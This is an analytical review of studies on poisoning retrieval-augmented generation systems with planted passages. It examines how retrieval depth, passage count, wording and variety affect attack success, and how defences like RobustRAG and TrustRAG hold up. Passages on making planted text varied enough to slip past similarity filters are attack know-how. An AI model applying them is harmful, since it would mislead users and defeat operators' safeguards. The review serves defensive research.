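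Pereira and colleagues summarised the results with a linear regression, which estimates how much each setting changes a result on average while the other settings stay the same. Each estimate is relative to a reference setting, which is k = 2 for retrieval depth. Because the study ran every combination of settings, the estimate for k = 5 is the average over the 144 configurations with k = 5 minus the average over the 144 with k = 2.

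Exposure was 4.2 percentage points higher at k = 3 than at k = 2, and 9.2 points higher at k = 5 than at k = 2. Only the choice of retriever and the choice of dataset had larger effects. Exposure was 17.0 points lower with the graph-based retriever than with BM25, and 10.3 points lower on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA. Exposure on HotpotQA was close to its maximum at the larger depths, which probably limited the average increase.

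The effect of depth on the answers is harder to determine because the study's second table lists only the five largest effects on each result. Depth is listed for abstentions, which fell by 3.9 points at k = 3 and 5.4 points at k = 5. It is not listed for attack success or correct answers, so it raised or lowered them by no more than the smallest effects listed, which are 4.4 points for attack success and 6.0 points for correct answers.

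Pereira and colleagues sort replies into target answers, correct answers and abstentions. If these categories cover every reply, the changes in their rates must add up to zero for any setting. They do, to within rounding, for all three settings where the table gives all three numbers. For instance, replacing Llama 4 Scout with gpt-oss-120b lowered abstentions by 8.0 points and correct answers by 8.8, and raised target answers by 16.9.

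At k = 5, abstentions fell by 5.4 points, so target answers and correct answers together must have risen by the same amount. Since correct answers can have risen by at most 6.0 points, the change in attack success lies between −0.6 and +4.4 points. By the same reasoning, correct answers rose by at least 1.0 point. Exposure therefore increased by 9.2 points, while attack success increased by less than half as much, if at all, and the model answered more questions correctly. This is consistent with the larger context also bringing in useful genuine passages.

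Results varied widely between configurations around these averages. The study also fitted a regression with interactions, which measure how far the effect of a combination of factors departs from the sum of their separate effects. For attack success, the largest interaction was between question set and retriever, with an average size of 0.155. The interaction between question set, retriever and depth was second at 0.134, while the one between just retriever and depth was 0.056. These figures average absolute values, so they don't show whether depth helped or hurt the attacker. According to the paper's discussion of its charts, a larger k often raised attack success with the weaker retrievers, while a better retriever and strong genuine evidence limited the effect.

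The study stops at k = 5, so it can't show whether success would have fallen at k = 10 or 20. All 432 configurations use the same 100 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair from each question set. Pereira and colleagues chose these pairs for comparability, not to represent either set. The way documents were split made almost no difference, so the study is closer to 108 tests run four times each than to 432 separate tests. It also used only one kind of planted passage.

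### Five weaker passages

In a follow-up, *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread the false claim over five passages per question, each giving it only partial support. They dropped the document-splitting settings, which reduced the design to 108 configurations, and kept the other factors.

Retrieving more passages had a larger effect this time. Compared with k = 2, exposure rose by 8.2 points at k = 3 and by 14.1 points at k = 5. At k = 5, attack success rose by 7.6 points and abstentions fell by 5.6, so correct answers must have fallen by about 2.0. In net terms, most of the additional target answers replaced abstentions.

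Pereira, Maia and Praça attribute the rise to accumulation, in which a deeper search retrieves several weak passages that together mislead the model. This is plausible, but exposure measures only whether at least one planted passage was retrieved, not how many. The rise could also come from exposure alone. If the attack succeeded on 54% of the newly exposed questions and nothing else changed, success would increase by 0.54 × 14.1 = 7.6 points. Reporting the number of planted passages in context at each depth would help separate the two explanations.

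The strongest interaction in the follow-up was between MS MARCO, BGE and k = 5, where attack success was 14.2 points higher than the simpler effects would predict. BGE generally ranked planted passages lower than BM25 did, especially on MS MARCO. A good retriever may therefore protect a system at k = 2 by ranking planted passages just below the cutoff, but lose some of that advantage at k = 5, where those passages can be retrieved.

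### A second copy of the database

Both studies also tested whether a second database protects the system. The second database contained the same genuine documents as the first, so it added no new information. The table gives changes in percentage points. The first row compares two databases, one of them poisoned, with a single poisoned database. The second row shows the effect of poisoning the other copy as well.

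| Change | Success, original study | Correct answers, original study | Success, follow-up | Correct answers, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a clean copy | −4.4 | +6.0 | −8.4 | +12.4 |
| Poisoning that copy too | +6.2 | −6.6 | +11.0 | −11.6 |

Adding a clean copy of the database reduced the attack's success, but poisoning the copy as well more than cancelled the reduction. Success with both copies poisoned was higher than with a single poisoned database, by 1.8 points in the original study and 2.6 points in the follow-up. The rate of correct answers changed by no more than a point. Duplicating the planted and genuine material together therefore had little effect, which suggests that the balance between them matters more than the amount of either.

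In the original study, the clean copy pushed the highest-ranked planted passage down by 1.7 places on average. Pushing planted passages out of the context can explain only part of the clean copy's benefit. In the follow-up, the clean copy changed exposure by no more than 3.5 points, because a larger effect would have appeared among the five listed. Even if every question that lost its planted passages had been a successful attack, that would account for only 3.5 of the 8.4 points. The rest must come from dilution, where planted passages are still in context but the model follows them less often.

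The benefit to an operator depends on keeping the attacker's passages out of the second copy. A backup that automatically copies every new document from the main database would also copy the planted passages.

### Exposure when the retriever returns ten documents

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how exposure depends on the amount of planted material. They fixed k at ten and did not measure answers, so their results concern only what would reach the model. Their planted documents repeated the question and added a standard text from a prompt-injection benchmark.

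The experiments used 300 queries from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 323 from NFCorpus, a medical set. The table shows results for a retriever that combines BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older method that compares texts by which words tend to occur together. For each query, the collection included the documents planted for that query but none planted for other queries.

| Planted documents per query | SciFact, exposure | SciFact, relevant document retrieved | NFCorpus, exposure | NFCorpus, relevant document retrieved |
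|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.3% | 0% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 64.7% | 88.9% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 59.3% | 90.7% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 54.7% | 91.0% | 55.1% |

Exposure leveled off at the first planted document, but the attack did not, because additional planted documents still reached the context. On SciFact, the planted share of the context rose from 10% with one planted document to 50% with five, and the retriever returned a relevant document for fewer and fewer queries.

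On NFCorpus, the ten retrieved documents included an average of 4.2 of the five planted ones. Since 9% of queries retrieved no planted documents, the rest averaged 4.6, so for most queries the retriever returned either nearly all of the planted documents or none.

Sung and colleagues then put the planted documents for every query into the collection at once. This raised the planted fraction of the collection from about 0.1% to 22% on SciFact and 31% on NFCorpus. With latent semantic analysis alone, the average number of planted documents among the ten retrieved on NFCorpus rose from 3.6 to 7.2. But exposure to a document planted for the query being run fell from 82.4% to 80.5%, because documents planted for other queries took some of the places, as also happened in Lu and colleagues' test.

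(One result from this test is puzzling. With BM25 on NFCorpus, exposure to the right planted documents rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when the others joined the collection. More competitors can't improve a document's rank if all scores stay fixed, as the study's description implies, so the retriever may have recalculated its word statistics or broken ties differently.)

Exposure also depended on how closely the planted documents matched the query. On 162 long SciFact queries, exposure was 39.5% when the five planted documents shared only two randomly chosen words with the query, and 89.5% when they shared four. Documents that match this loosely are the most likely to rank just below the cutoff when a system retrieves only a few documents. But the study fixed k at ten, so it didn't measure how many of them a system retrieving three or five documents would have missed.

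## Defences that answer from each passage separately

In almost all the experiments so far, the model read the retrieved passages together, so a planted passage could change how it treated the genuine ones. An operator can instead have the model answer from each passage alone and then combine the answers. The wording of a planted passage then matters much less, and the outcome depends more on how many genuine passages can answer the question on their own.

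### How RobustRAG works

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence of this kind called RobustRAG. It divides the k retrieved passages into groups, with one passage per group by default, and the model answers the question separately from each group. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer from its own group. If a group contains nothing relevant, the model is supposed to reply "I don't know".

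RobustRAG then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. Voting works poorly on free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words, so Xiang and colleagues designed two other methods for it.

The keyword method extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within an answer doesn't raise its count. RobustRAG keeps the keywords whose count is at least

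μ = min(α × n, β)

where n is the number of groups that gave an answer other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. The model then writes the final reply from the question and the surviving keywords, without seeing any of the passages.

The decoding method builds the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when reading each group, and it normally picks the token with the highest total. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a planted passage can add at most 1 to any total.

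The keyword threshold filters out very little when k is small. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, a keyword found in only one answer is removed only if 0.3 × n is greater than 1, so n, the number of answers, must be at least four. If three or fewer of five retrieved passages yield an answer, a single planted passage is enough to put the target answer among the keywords. The model may still choose the correct answer if it is also among the keywords.

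### A vote over ten passages

Majority voting is the easiest version to work through. Suppose that k = 10, every planted passage yields the target answer, and every genuine passage yields either the correct answer or "I don't know". With m planted passages in context and u genuine ones that yield no answer, the correct answer gets 10 − m − u votes. The target answer wins if

m > 10 − m − u, or equivalently m > (10 − u)/2

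| Genuine passages with no answer (u) | Planted passages for a tie | Planted passages to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | – | 1 |

The attacker needs six planted passages if every genuine passage answers the question, but only one if none of them does.

For a single question, the curve is a step, because planted passages have no effect until their number reaches the threshold, and further ones change nothing. A curve for many questions can still be smooth, because the threshold differs between questions. In an invented example, the correct answer gets no votes on 10% of questions, one vote on 15%, two on 20%, three on 20%, four on 15% and more on the rest. Planted passages displace only genuine passages that yield no answer, and the correct answer wins ties. One, two, three, four and five planted passages then succeed on 10%,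 25%, 45%, 65% and 80% of questions respectively. The third and fourth passages each add 20 points, more than the second does, so this curve has no plateau at two or three.

### What the guarantee covers

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that RobustRAG will answer correctly whatever the planted passages contain. The proof for voting starts from the k passages retrieved without an attack. If m planted passages enter the context, they push out the m lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving k − m. If the leading answer among those k − m passages leads the runner-up by more than m votes, the planted passages can't overturn it.

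Suppose a context of ten passages contains one planted passage and nine genuine ones. Of the genuine passages, four yield the correct answer, one yields another answer and four yield none. The correct answer leads by three votes, so one planted passage can't change the result. A second planted passage displaces a genuine one. If the displaced passage supported the correct answer, the lead falls to two, which is no longer more than the number of planted passages, and the guarantee fails. Each additional planted passage therefore adds a vote for the attacker and may also remove one for the correct answer.

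When five of the ten passages are planted, the lead can't exceed five votes, so the guarantee never holds. The free-text methods need a more complex proof, but their guarantee also fell to zero at that number in the experiments.

The guarantee holds for any planted text at any rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But it assumes a limit on the number of planted passages in context (m), not on the total number planted (N), and it no longer applies if the attacker gets more planted passages retrieved than that limit.

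The main tests used k = 10 and m = 1, with passages from Google Search. The table gives results for 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a question set about recent news. The last column is the share of questions for which the proof guarantees a correct answer.

| Model | Method | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
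| Mistral 7B | decoding | 69% | 62% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B | keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | decoding | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | keywords | 65% | 56% | 38% |

The two accuracy columns show results without an attack. Xiang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions as minimal in most cases. That is fair for the two smaller models, except Mistral with decoding, but GPT-3.5 lost nine points. The guarantee covered 26% to 37% of questions on Natural Questions and 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions. It still covered more than half of the multiple-choice questions when three of the ten passages were planted.

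A defence may still answer a question correctly under a real attack even if its guarantee doesn't cover that question. Against Mistral on RealtimeQA, a single planted passage that repeated its false claim ten times succeeded on 80% of questions without a defence and on 15% with the keyword method. Accuracy with the keyword method under this attack was 72%, almost twice the guaranteed 38%.

The guarantee depends on genuine passages that answer the question, and most Natural Questions items have few of them. Retrieving more passages can help. Raising k from 2 to 20 improved both accuracy and the guarantee, with smaller gains beyond ten. Irrelevant passages do less harm here than in an ordinary system, because answers of "I don't know" are not counted in the vote.

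Larger groups usually improve accuracy but weaken the guarantee. Putting three passages in each group removed Mistral's seven-point loss with decoding, but it leaves only four groups at k = 10. If all ten passages form one group, the system works like an ordinary one. The defence also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question in tests with Mistral. Ten separate calls don't take ten times as long because each one processes only a single passage.

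### Why persuasive wording stops helping

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG at k = 5 against their five kinds of planted passage, planting one passage per question. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, RobustRAG cut the success rate of a bare assertion from 68% to 18%, and of a passage denying the correct answer from 89% to 17%. The table gives success rates without and then with the defence, averaged over six models.

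| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 55% → 15% | 60% → 29% | 43% → 12% |
| Instruction | 72% → 14% | 77% → 32% | 73% → 11% |
| Invented authority | 69% → 16% | 72% → 29% | 60% → 12% |
| Correct answer outdated | 75% → 15% | 78% → 32% | 69% → 13% |
| Correct answer denied | 78% → 14% | 79% → 31% | 71% → 10% |

Without a defence, the most effective kind of planted passage beats the least effective by 19 to 30 points, depending on the question set. With RobustRAG, the five kinds are within three points of each other. This is expected because the model answers from each passage separately. When it reads only one passage, it usually gives the answer that passage asserts, even without supporting arguments, so a more persuasive passage adds little. Reasons to distrust other sources don't help either, because the model sees no other sources.

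Rates remain much higher on HotpotQA, reaching 44% for an instruction-like passage against Llama 3.1 8B. This is probably because a genuine passage often contains only one of the facts needed and may lead the model to answer "I don't know", while the planted passage contains a complete answer. Xiang and colleagues did not test questions that need several facts, but they suggest splitting them into simpler questions and applying RobustRAG to each.

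Dahal and Xiong found that their adaptation of the keyword method gave less protection, again with one planted passage and k = 5. The share of Llama 3 8B replies that endorsed the target answer, as classified by their judge model, fell from 42% to 20% on Natural Questions but only from 35% to 34% on HotpotQA. By string matching, the HotpotQA rate stayed at 60%, because the defence stopped 15 successful attacks but produced the target answer on 15 other questions where the attack had failed without it.

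Part of the problem may be that the separate passages often yielded no answer. In a test on 200 questions without an attack, the keyword method abstained on 86 because it had no answers to combine. If those questions are typical, a single planted passage would face no competing answers on about four questions in ten.

An early error in this study created a false plateau. The program saved only the first line of each final reply, and the measured HotpotQA success rates were 23% with one planted passage and 26% with five. With the full replies restored, the rates were 60% and 91%.

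### From one planted passage to five

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen et al.) tested the same defence with five planted passages per question. Two of its models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also appear in the DenialRAG study, and both studies used Contriever and k = 5. Their combined results allow a rough comparison of one and five PoisonedRAG passages.

The table also includes TrustRAG, which groups similar passages, discards suspicious groups and then has the model check the remaining passages against its own knowledge. Each cell gives success with one planted passage, then with five.

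| Model and question set | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 68% → 91% | 18% → 48% | 63% → 5% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 73% → 89% | 39% → 72% | 70% → 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 56% → 86% | 17% → 38% | 47% → 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 55% → 90% | 38% → 59% | 53% → 3% |

Planting more passages made the attack more effective against RobustRAG but less effective against TrustRAG. TrustRAG's filter looks for similar passages, so five passages written for the same purpose are easier to detect than a single one, which resembles nothing else in the context.

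The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different questions and planted passages. Chen and colleagues also score replies more strictly, which lowers the rates for five passages. This stricter scoring makes the rise against RobustRAG more convincing but may exaggerate the fall against TrustRAG. Dahal and Xiong scored replies the same way for both numbers of planted passages and also saw a fall against TrustRAG, from 60% to 32% on HotpotQA and from 46% to 14% on Natural Questions.

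Five planted passages usually fill all five places and would win any vote, so RobustRAG's guarantee no longer applies. Its rates of 38% to 72% may therefore seem low. The remaining protection probably comes from the last step of the keyword method, where the model receives only keywords and may rely more on its own memory.

### Similar passages and varied passages

Chen and colleagues designed their attack to get past filters like TrustRAG. The attack keeps the number of planted passages fixed but varies their style and the support they offer for the target answer. One passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer instead of adding more direct support for the target answer.

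PoisonedRAG passages differ in wording, but Contriever gives them similar vectors. On HotpotQA, the average cosine similarity between passages planted for the same question was 0.90 for PoisonedRAG and 0.71 for the varied passages. SeCon-RAG also filters out groups of similar passages, while RAGuard checks for unusual text and for passages that match the question suspiciously well. The next table compares the success of PoisonedRAG and the varied passages when an attacker without access to the retriever plants five passages. The results are averaged over three models.

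| System | HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA, varied | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% | 58% | 81% |

Variety made almost no difference without a defence, so five similar passages seem to change a model's answer about as often as five varied ones. It also made little difference against RobustRAG, which counts each passage once however it is written. Variety helped the attack when a defence filtered the passages. Removing the limits on shared wording between passages reduced the share of planted passages that survived the similarity filter from 91% to 43%, and reduced success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG from 44% to 27%, while success without a defence remained at 93% to 95%.

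Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages. Their averages cover the undefended system and eight defences, both question sets, three models, and attackers with and without access to the retriever.

| Planted count | Direct support only | With one passage casting doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

Success rose by about six points from two planted passages to three, and by about the same amount from three to five. Having one passage cast doubt instead of giving direct support added about seven points at every count, so three planted passages with one casting doubt did slightly better than five that all gave direct support.

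An average like this can hide opposite trends. For PoisonedRAG passages without retriever access, average success on HotpotQA fell from one planted passage to two, then rose up to five. The likely reason is that the filters could detect a pair of similar passages, which at first lowered the average more than the second passage raised it against the other systems. The study gives no separate curve for each defence and kept k at five throughout, so it can't show whether varied passages resist dilution better than similar ones.

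### When the target answer is blocked

A system can avoid the attacker's target answer and still be wrong. Dahal and Xiong give the example of a question about which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand involves cattle worship. The correct answer is Sohrai and the target was Pongal, but the system answered "Govatsa Dwadashi".

They also found that a defence can damage correct answers when there is no attack. Without a defence, the judge model rated the replies to 92 of 200 Natural Questions items as correct. With the keyword method, it rated the replies to 56 of those 92 items as correct, 17 as wrong and 19 as uncertain.

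Retrieving more passages without any other defence can have a similarly limited benefit. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, retrieving 10 passages instead of 5 cut the share of replies containing the target answer from 96% to 78%, but exact matches with the correct answer rose only from 1% to 3%. Exact matching is very strict, and even without an attack only 19% of replies passed it when 10 passages were retrieved.

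## Why each further planted passage adds less

When Zou and colleagues set the number of planted passages in the context by hand, the second added 22 percentage points to the success rate on average, the third 15, the fourth 8 and the fifth 7. The gains could shrink for several reasons. The context may have no room for more planted passages. Each passage may be another chance to mislead the model, but with fewer failed attacks left to turn into successes. The success rate may depend on the share of passages that are planted rather than their number. Later passages may also just repeat the first one, or the model's answers to some questions may not change however often the false claim is repeated. These explanations predict different numbers, so the published results can rule some of them out, at least in part.

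### A full context

If the retriever returns as many planted passages as will fit, m is the smaller of N and k, and the formula for overall success reduces to

S(N, k) = g(min(N, k), k)

Once N reaches k, the maximum number of planted passages that can be retrieved stops rising, which is why the PoisonedRAG curve was flat beyond five planted passages. This limit can't explain a plateau at two or three planted passages in the same system, because two or three of the five retrieved places could still go to additional planted passages.

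It would produce that plateau in a system that retrieves only two or three passages, as two thirds of the configurations in Pereira and colleagues' factorial study do.

In PoisonedRAG, success kept rising beyond N = 5 when k was 50, as a slot limit predicts. But that limit explains only where the curve must stop rising, not why the gains shrink before then. In the hand-set contexts, every planted passage was included, yet the gain still fell from 22 points to 8 before the context was full.

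### Separate chances to mislead the model

Suppose that each planted passage in context misleads the model with probability p, independently of the others. The attack fails only if all m of them fail, so

success = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.48, two passages give a success rate of 1 − 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.73. The m-th passage adds p × (1 − p)^(m − 1), which shrinks as m grows because each passage turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes, and fewer failures remain each time.

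The table compares the success rates predicted by the formula with those Zou and colleagues measured, where p is the measured rate with one planted passage. Each cell gives the predicted rate, then the measured rate, in percent.

| Question set | Access to retriever | p | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | 0.48 | 73 / 76 | 86 / 84 | 93 / 90 | 96 / 100 |
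| Natural Questions | yes | 0.40 | 64 / 67 | 78 / 83 | 87 / 92 | 92 / 97 |
| HotpotQA | no | 0.54 | 79 / 64 | 90 / 78 | 96 / 88 | 98 / 100 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 0.51 | 76 / 75 | 88 / 91 | 94 / 93 | 97 / 94 |
| MS MARCO | no | 0.44 | 69 / 65 | 82 / 84 | 90 / 93 | 94 / 99 |
| MS MARCO | yes | 0.35 | 58 / 56 | 73 / 75 | 82 / 87 | 88 / 93 |

The formula fits well for one with a single adjustable number. Five of the six series stay within about five points of the prediction at every count, and sampling error alone could produce differences of that size.

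The exception is HotpotQA without retriever access, where the formula is too high by 15 points at two planted passages, 12 at three and 8 at four. With p set to 0.40 instead of 0.54, the formula gives 64%, 78% and 87% for two, three and four passages, close to the measured rates of 64%, 78% and 88%. A single planted passage therefore did about 14 points better than the rest of the series implies. Scoring may be part of the reason, because the string search overcounts most when the context is mixed, and some HotpotQA questions name the target answer themselves.

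The formula also fits the results of Dahal and Xiong's full attacks, where the retriever chose the passages, reasonably well. Based on their results for one planted passage, it predicts rates between 99% and 100% for five, and they measured between 92% and 100%. This is a weak test, though, since nearly any explanation predicts a rate close to 100% with five planted passages.

Treating each planted passage as a separate chance of success greatly overestimates the results for the LightRAG system that answered questions about British building rules. If the chances were independent, five passages would have raised success from 16.0% to 58% in one half of the test and from 10.7% to 43% in the other. The actual rates were 21.8% and 26.7%.

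### Where a curve seems to flatten

If the formula is roughly right for ordinary systems, where a curve appears to level off depends mainly on p. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, p ranged from 25% for a bare assertion to 94% for a denial of the correct answer, depending on the model and question set. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, that the formula would predict from further passages of the same kind.

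| Success with one passage | Second adds | Third adds | Fourth adds | Fifth adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 49% (average for bare assertions) | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 73% | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 94% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test with 100 questions can hardly detect a gain of five points. An experimenter working with the third row would therefore see a plateau from about the third passage on, and one working with the first row would see none up to five. Both could be studying the same mechanism. (These are extrapolations, because Zhurekbay and colleagues planted only one passage per question.)

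### Why the formula fits better than it should

The good fit is suspicious. The formula assumes that every question is equally easy to attack, which is certainly false, and differences between questions can only lower the curve.

For example, suppose that half of the questions are easy, with p = 0.8, and half are hard, with p = 0.1, so the average is 0.45. If every question had p = 0.45, the success rate with one to five passages would be 45%, 70%, 83%, 91% and 95%. With the mixture, it is 45%, 58%, 63%, 67% and 70%. A mixture like this plateaus early because the first passage or two succeed on most of the easy questions, leaving almost only hard ones.

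So the measured rates should fall below the formula, and further below it as m grows. But in three of Zou and colleagues' series, they are three to five percentage points above it at four and five passages. A mixture of easy and hard questions also implies that each added passage converts a smaller fraction of the remaining failures, while the formula implies a constant fraction, about 45% when averaged over all six series. The measured averages are 40% for the second passage, 47% for the third, 46% for the fourth and 70% for the fifth.

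Something must therefore be making the later passages more effective, enough to offset the hard questions. The obvious explanation is the loss of genuine passages, since the fraction jumps to 70% when the fifth planted passage replaces the last genuine one. If so, the formula fits because two errors roughly cancel, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel in another system.

The LightRAG results are consistent with that, because the planted passages did not push out genuine ones and the gains were much smaller than the formula predicts. Stricter scoring probably also accounts for some of the shortfall.

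### Number or share

With k fixed at five, each added planted passage replaces a genuine one, so the results cannot show whether the model responds to the number of planted passages or to their share of the retrieved passages.

Separating the effect of the number of planted passages from that of their share requires changing k, the number of passages retrieved. On HotpotQA without retriever access, the attack succeeded on 54% of questions when one of five retrieved passages was planted (a 20% share) and on 41% when five of fifty were planted (a 10% share).

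This is enough to reject the idea that only the number counts. Five separate chances at p = 0.54 would give 98%. For five chances to give 41%, each would have to succeed with probability

1 − 0.59^(1/5) ≈ 0.10

so p would have dropped from 0.54 to 0.10. It can't be a fixed property of the passage, then, and must depend on what else the model reads.

The comparison doesn't prove that share is the deciding factor, because the context was also ten times as long. Share alone also fits other results poorly. For two small models, the success rate of a single passage denying the correct answer barely changed as its share fell from 100% to 5%.

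Part of the difficulty is that m/k counts every genuine passage equally, including those unrelated to the answer. Two lines of work suggest that models don't give all passages equal weight. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein edited paragraphs of evidence and measured how often models favored each one over conflicting evidence. They concluded that models rely too heavily on how relevant a passage is to the question. Planted passages are highly relevant in this sense because the attacker fits them to the question, whereas passages ranked fortieth or fiftieth usually are not.

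*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied older question-answering models that were trained specifically for the task and read up to 100 retrieved passages. The models mostly copied their answers from the passages, and a few of the most relevant passages influenced the answers far more than the rest.

The same study's design would suit poisoning research well. On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages retrieved for a Natural Questions item mentioned the correct answer. The researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one in 25%, 50%, 75% or all of these passages, choosing them at random, by retrieval score or by how much the model attended to them. They kept the number of passages, the context length and the irrelevant passages the same. At the 50% setting, about eight passages support the wrong answer and about eight the right one, so the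 altered passages make up about 8% of the context but half of the passages that state an answer.

A planted share of 8% or 10% can thus correspond to very different ratios of planted passages to genuine passages that contain the answer. If the 50-passage contexts in PoisonedRAG each held five such genuine passages, they held equal numbers of the two kinds, and a success rate of 41% would be unsurprising.

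Later research on conflicting evidence supports this but doesn't settle it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, cite two 2024 studies, by Xie and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, as evidence that language models tend to follow the majority of the passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi had found that when passages disagree, a model prefers the answer that matches what it learned in training. These tendencies can conflict in a poisoning attack, because the planted passages may be in the majority while the model's training usually favors the correct answer. Single planted passages succeed so often that a majority is evidently not required, contrary to the claim by Zhang and colleagues that planted passages must outnumber the correct ones.

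### Does repetition count as evidence?

Five paraphrases of one false claim contain little more information than a single copy. A careful reader who noticed this would give the later ones almost no weight. If language models did the same, the attack's success rate would level off after very few planted passages. Two studies from January 2026 tested whether models discount repeated claims in this way.

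Schuster and colleagues tested thirteen openly available models on invented people, places and organisations, so that the models could have no prior knowledge of them. Each of the 7,440 test items contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models had to choose between the two values. When each value appeared in only one table, most models favoured the value from a government source over the one from a social media user.

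The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved, in percentage points of probability.

| Change to the social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A second copy of the table, attributed to a second user | 33.9 |
| A second copy of the table, attributed to the same user | 30.0 |
| One table, attributed to both users | 6.2 |

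In the first two cases, all thirteen models switched to the social media value. A second copy of the same text from the same person, which adds no evidence, had nearly the full effect of a second witness, while a second witness without a second copy had little effect. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference.

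This result counts against the redundancy explanation, at least for the second copy. Schuster and colleagues did not test a third, fourth or fifth copy, so the effect could still fade quickly after the second. The second copy also raised that side's share of the tables from one half to two thirds, so it is again unclear whether the models responded to the repetition or to the changed balance.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested up to ten documents. His dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web documents each. For each of 200 randomly chosen questions, he recorded the model's answer without any documents, then added documents supporting the opposite answer until its answer changed. The added documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document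 in the other. "Needed" is the average number of documents it took to change the answer, counting only the questions on which it changed.

| Model | Distinct: answer changed | Distinct: needed | Paraphrased: answer changed | Paraphrased: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
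| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did for all four models, by 6 to 12 points. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as more believable after hearing it repeatedly.

However, the comparison may favour the paraphrases. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, so many questions probably ran out of distinct documents well before ten, while a program can generate any number of paraphrases. The safer conclusion is that paraphrases are not much worse than distinct documents. Where the answer did change, it took more paraphrases than distinct documents, so redundancy does seem to reduce the effect of each added passage.

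In a second experiment, Naphade started from a context that already held one document on each side. This setup is closer to a poisoning attack, where genuine passages are usually present. The models then needed more documents to change their answer and changed it much less often. With Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases also lost their effect sooner than distinct documents did. The smaller models did not show this pattern consistently, and paraphrases sometimes remained more effective.

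Redundancy may therefore contribute to the shrinking gains when a genuine passage contradicts the planted ones, at least for some models. It explains little of the results when all five passages are planted. In *Divide and Doubt*, five varied passages did about as well as five similar ones when there was no defence, though both were near 90%, which left little room for a difference.

The order of the documents has too small an effect to explain why the gains drop from 22 points to 7. A model that gives more weight to what it reads first would give later passages less, and Naphade found that Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first.

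### Questions that further passages don't change

Naphade's figures are stronger evidence that some questions' answers are harder to change than others than that added documents are redundant. With Llama 3.1 70B and distinct documents, up to ten documents changed the answers to 63% of questions. Those answers took 1.27 documents on average, and each took at least one, so at most 27% of them needed more than one. The first document therefore changed at least 73% of them, or at least 46% of all answers. If all answers were equally easy to change and each document had an independent 46% chance of changing one, four documents would have changed about 91% of answers, well above the 63% measured with up to ten.

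This curve does level off after one or two documents. It stops well below 100%, probably because the answers to about a third of the questions hardly change with this kind of evidence. The questions are disputed ones, and a model's training data may have included many arguments about them, so the fraction could be quite different for simple factual questions.

PoisonedRAG's attack failed much less often when planted passages filled all five places, on 17 of 600 attempts across the six series, partly because the attackers had already discarded most passages that did not work alone. Questions on which the attack fails even with a full set of planted passages therefore can't explain much of the shrinking gain, except on HotpotQA with retriever access, where success stopped at 94%. Questions that are hard to attack only while some genuine passages remain could still contribute.

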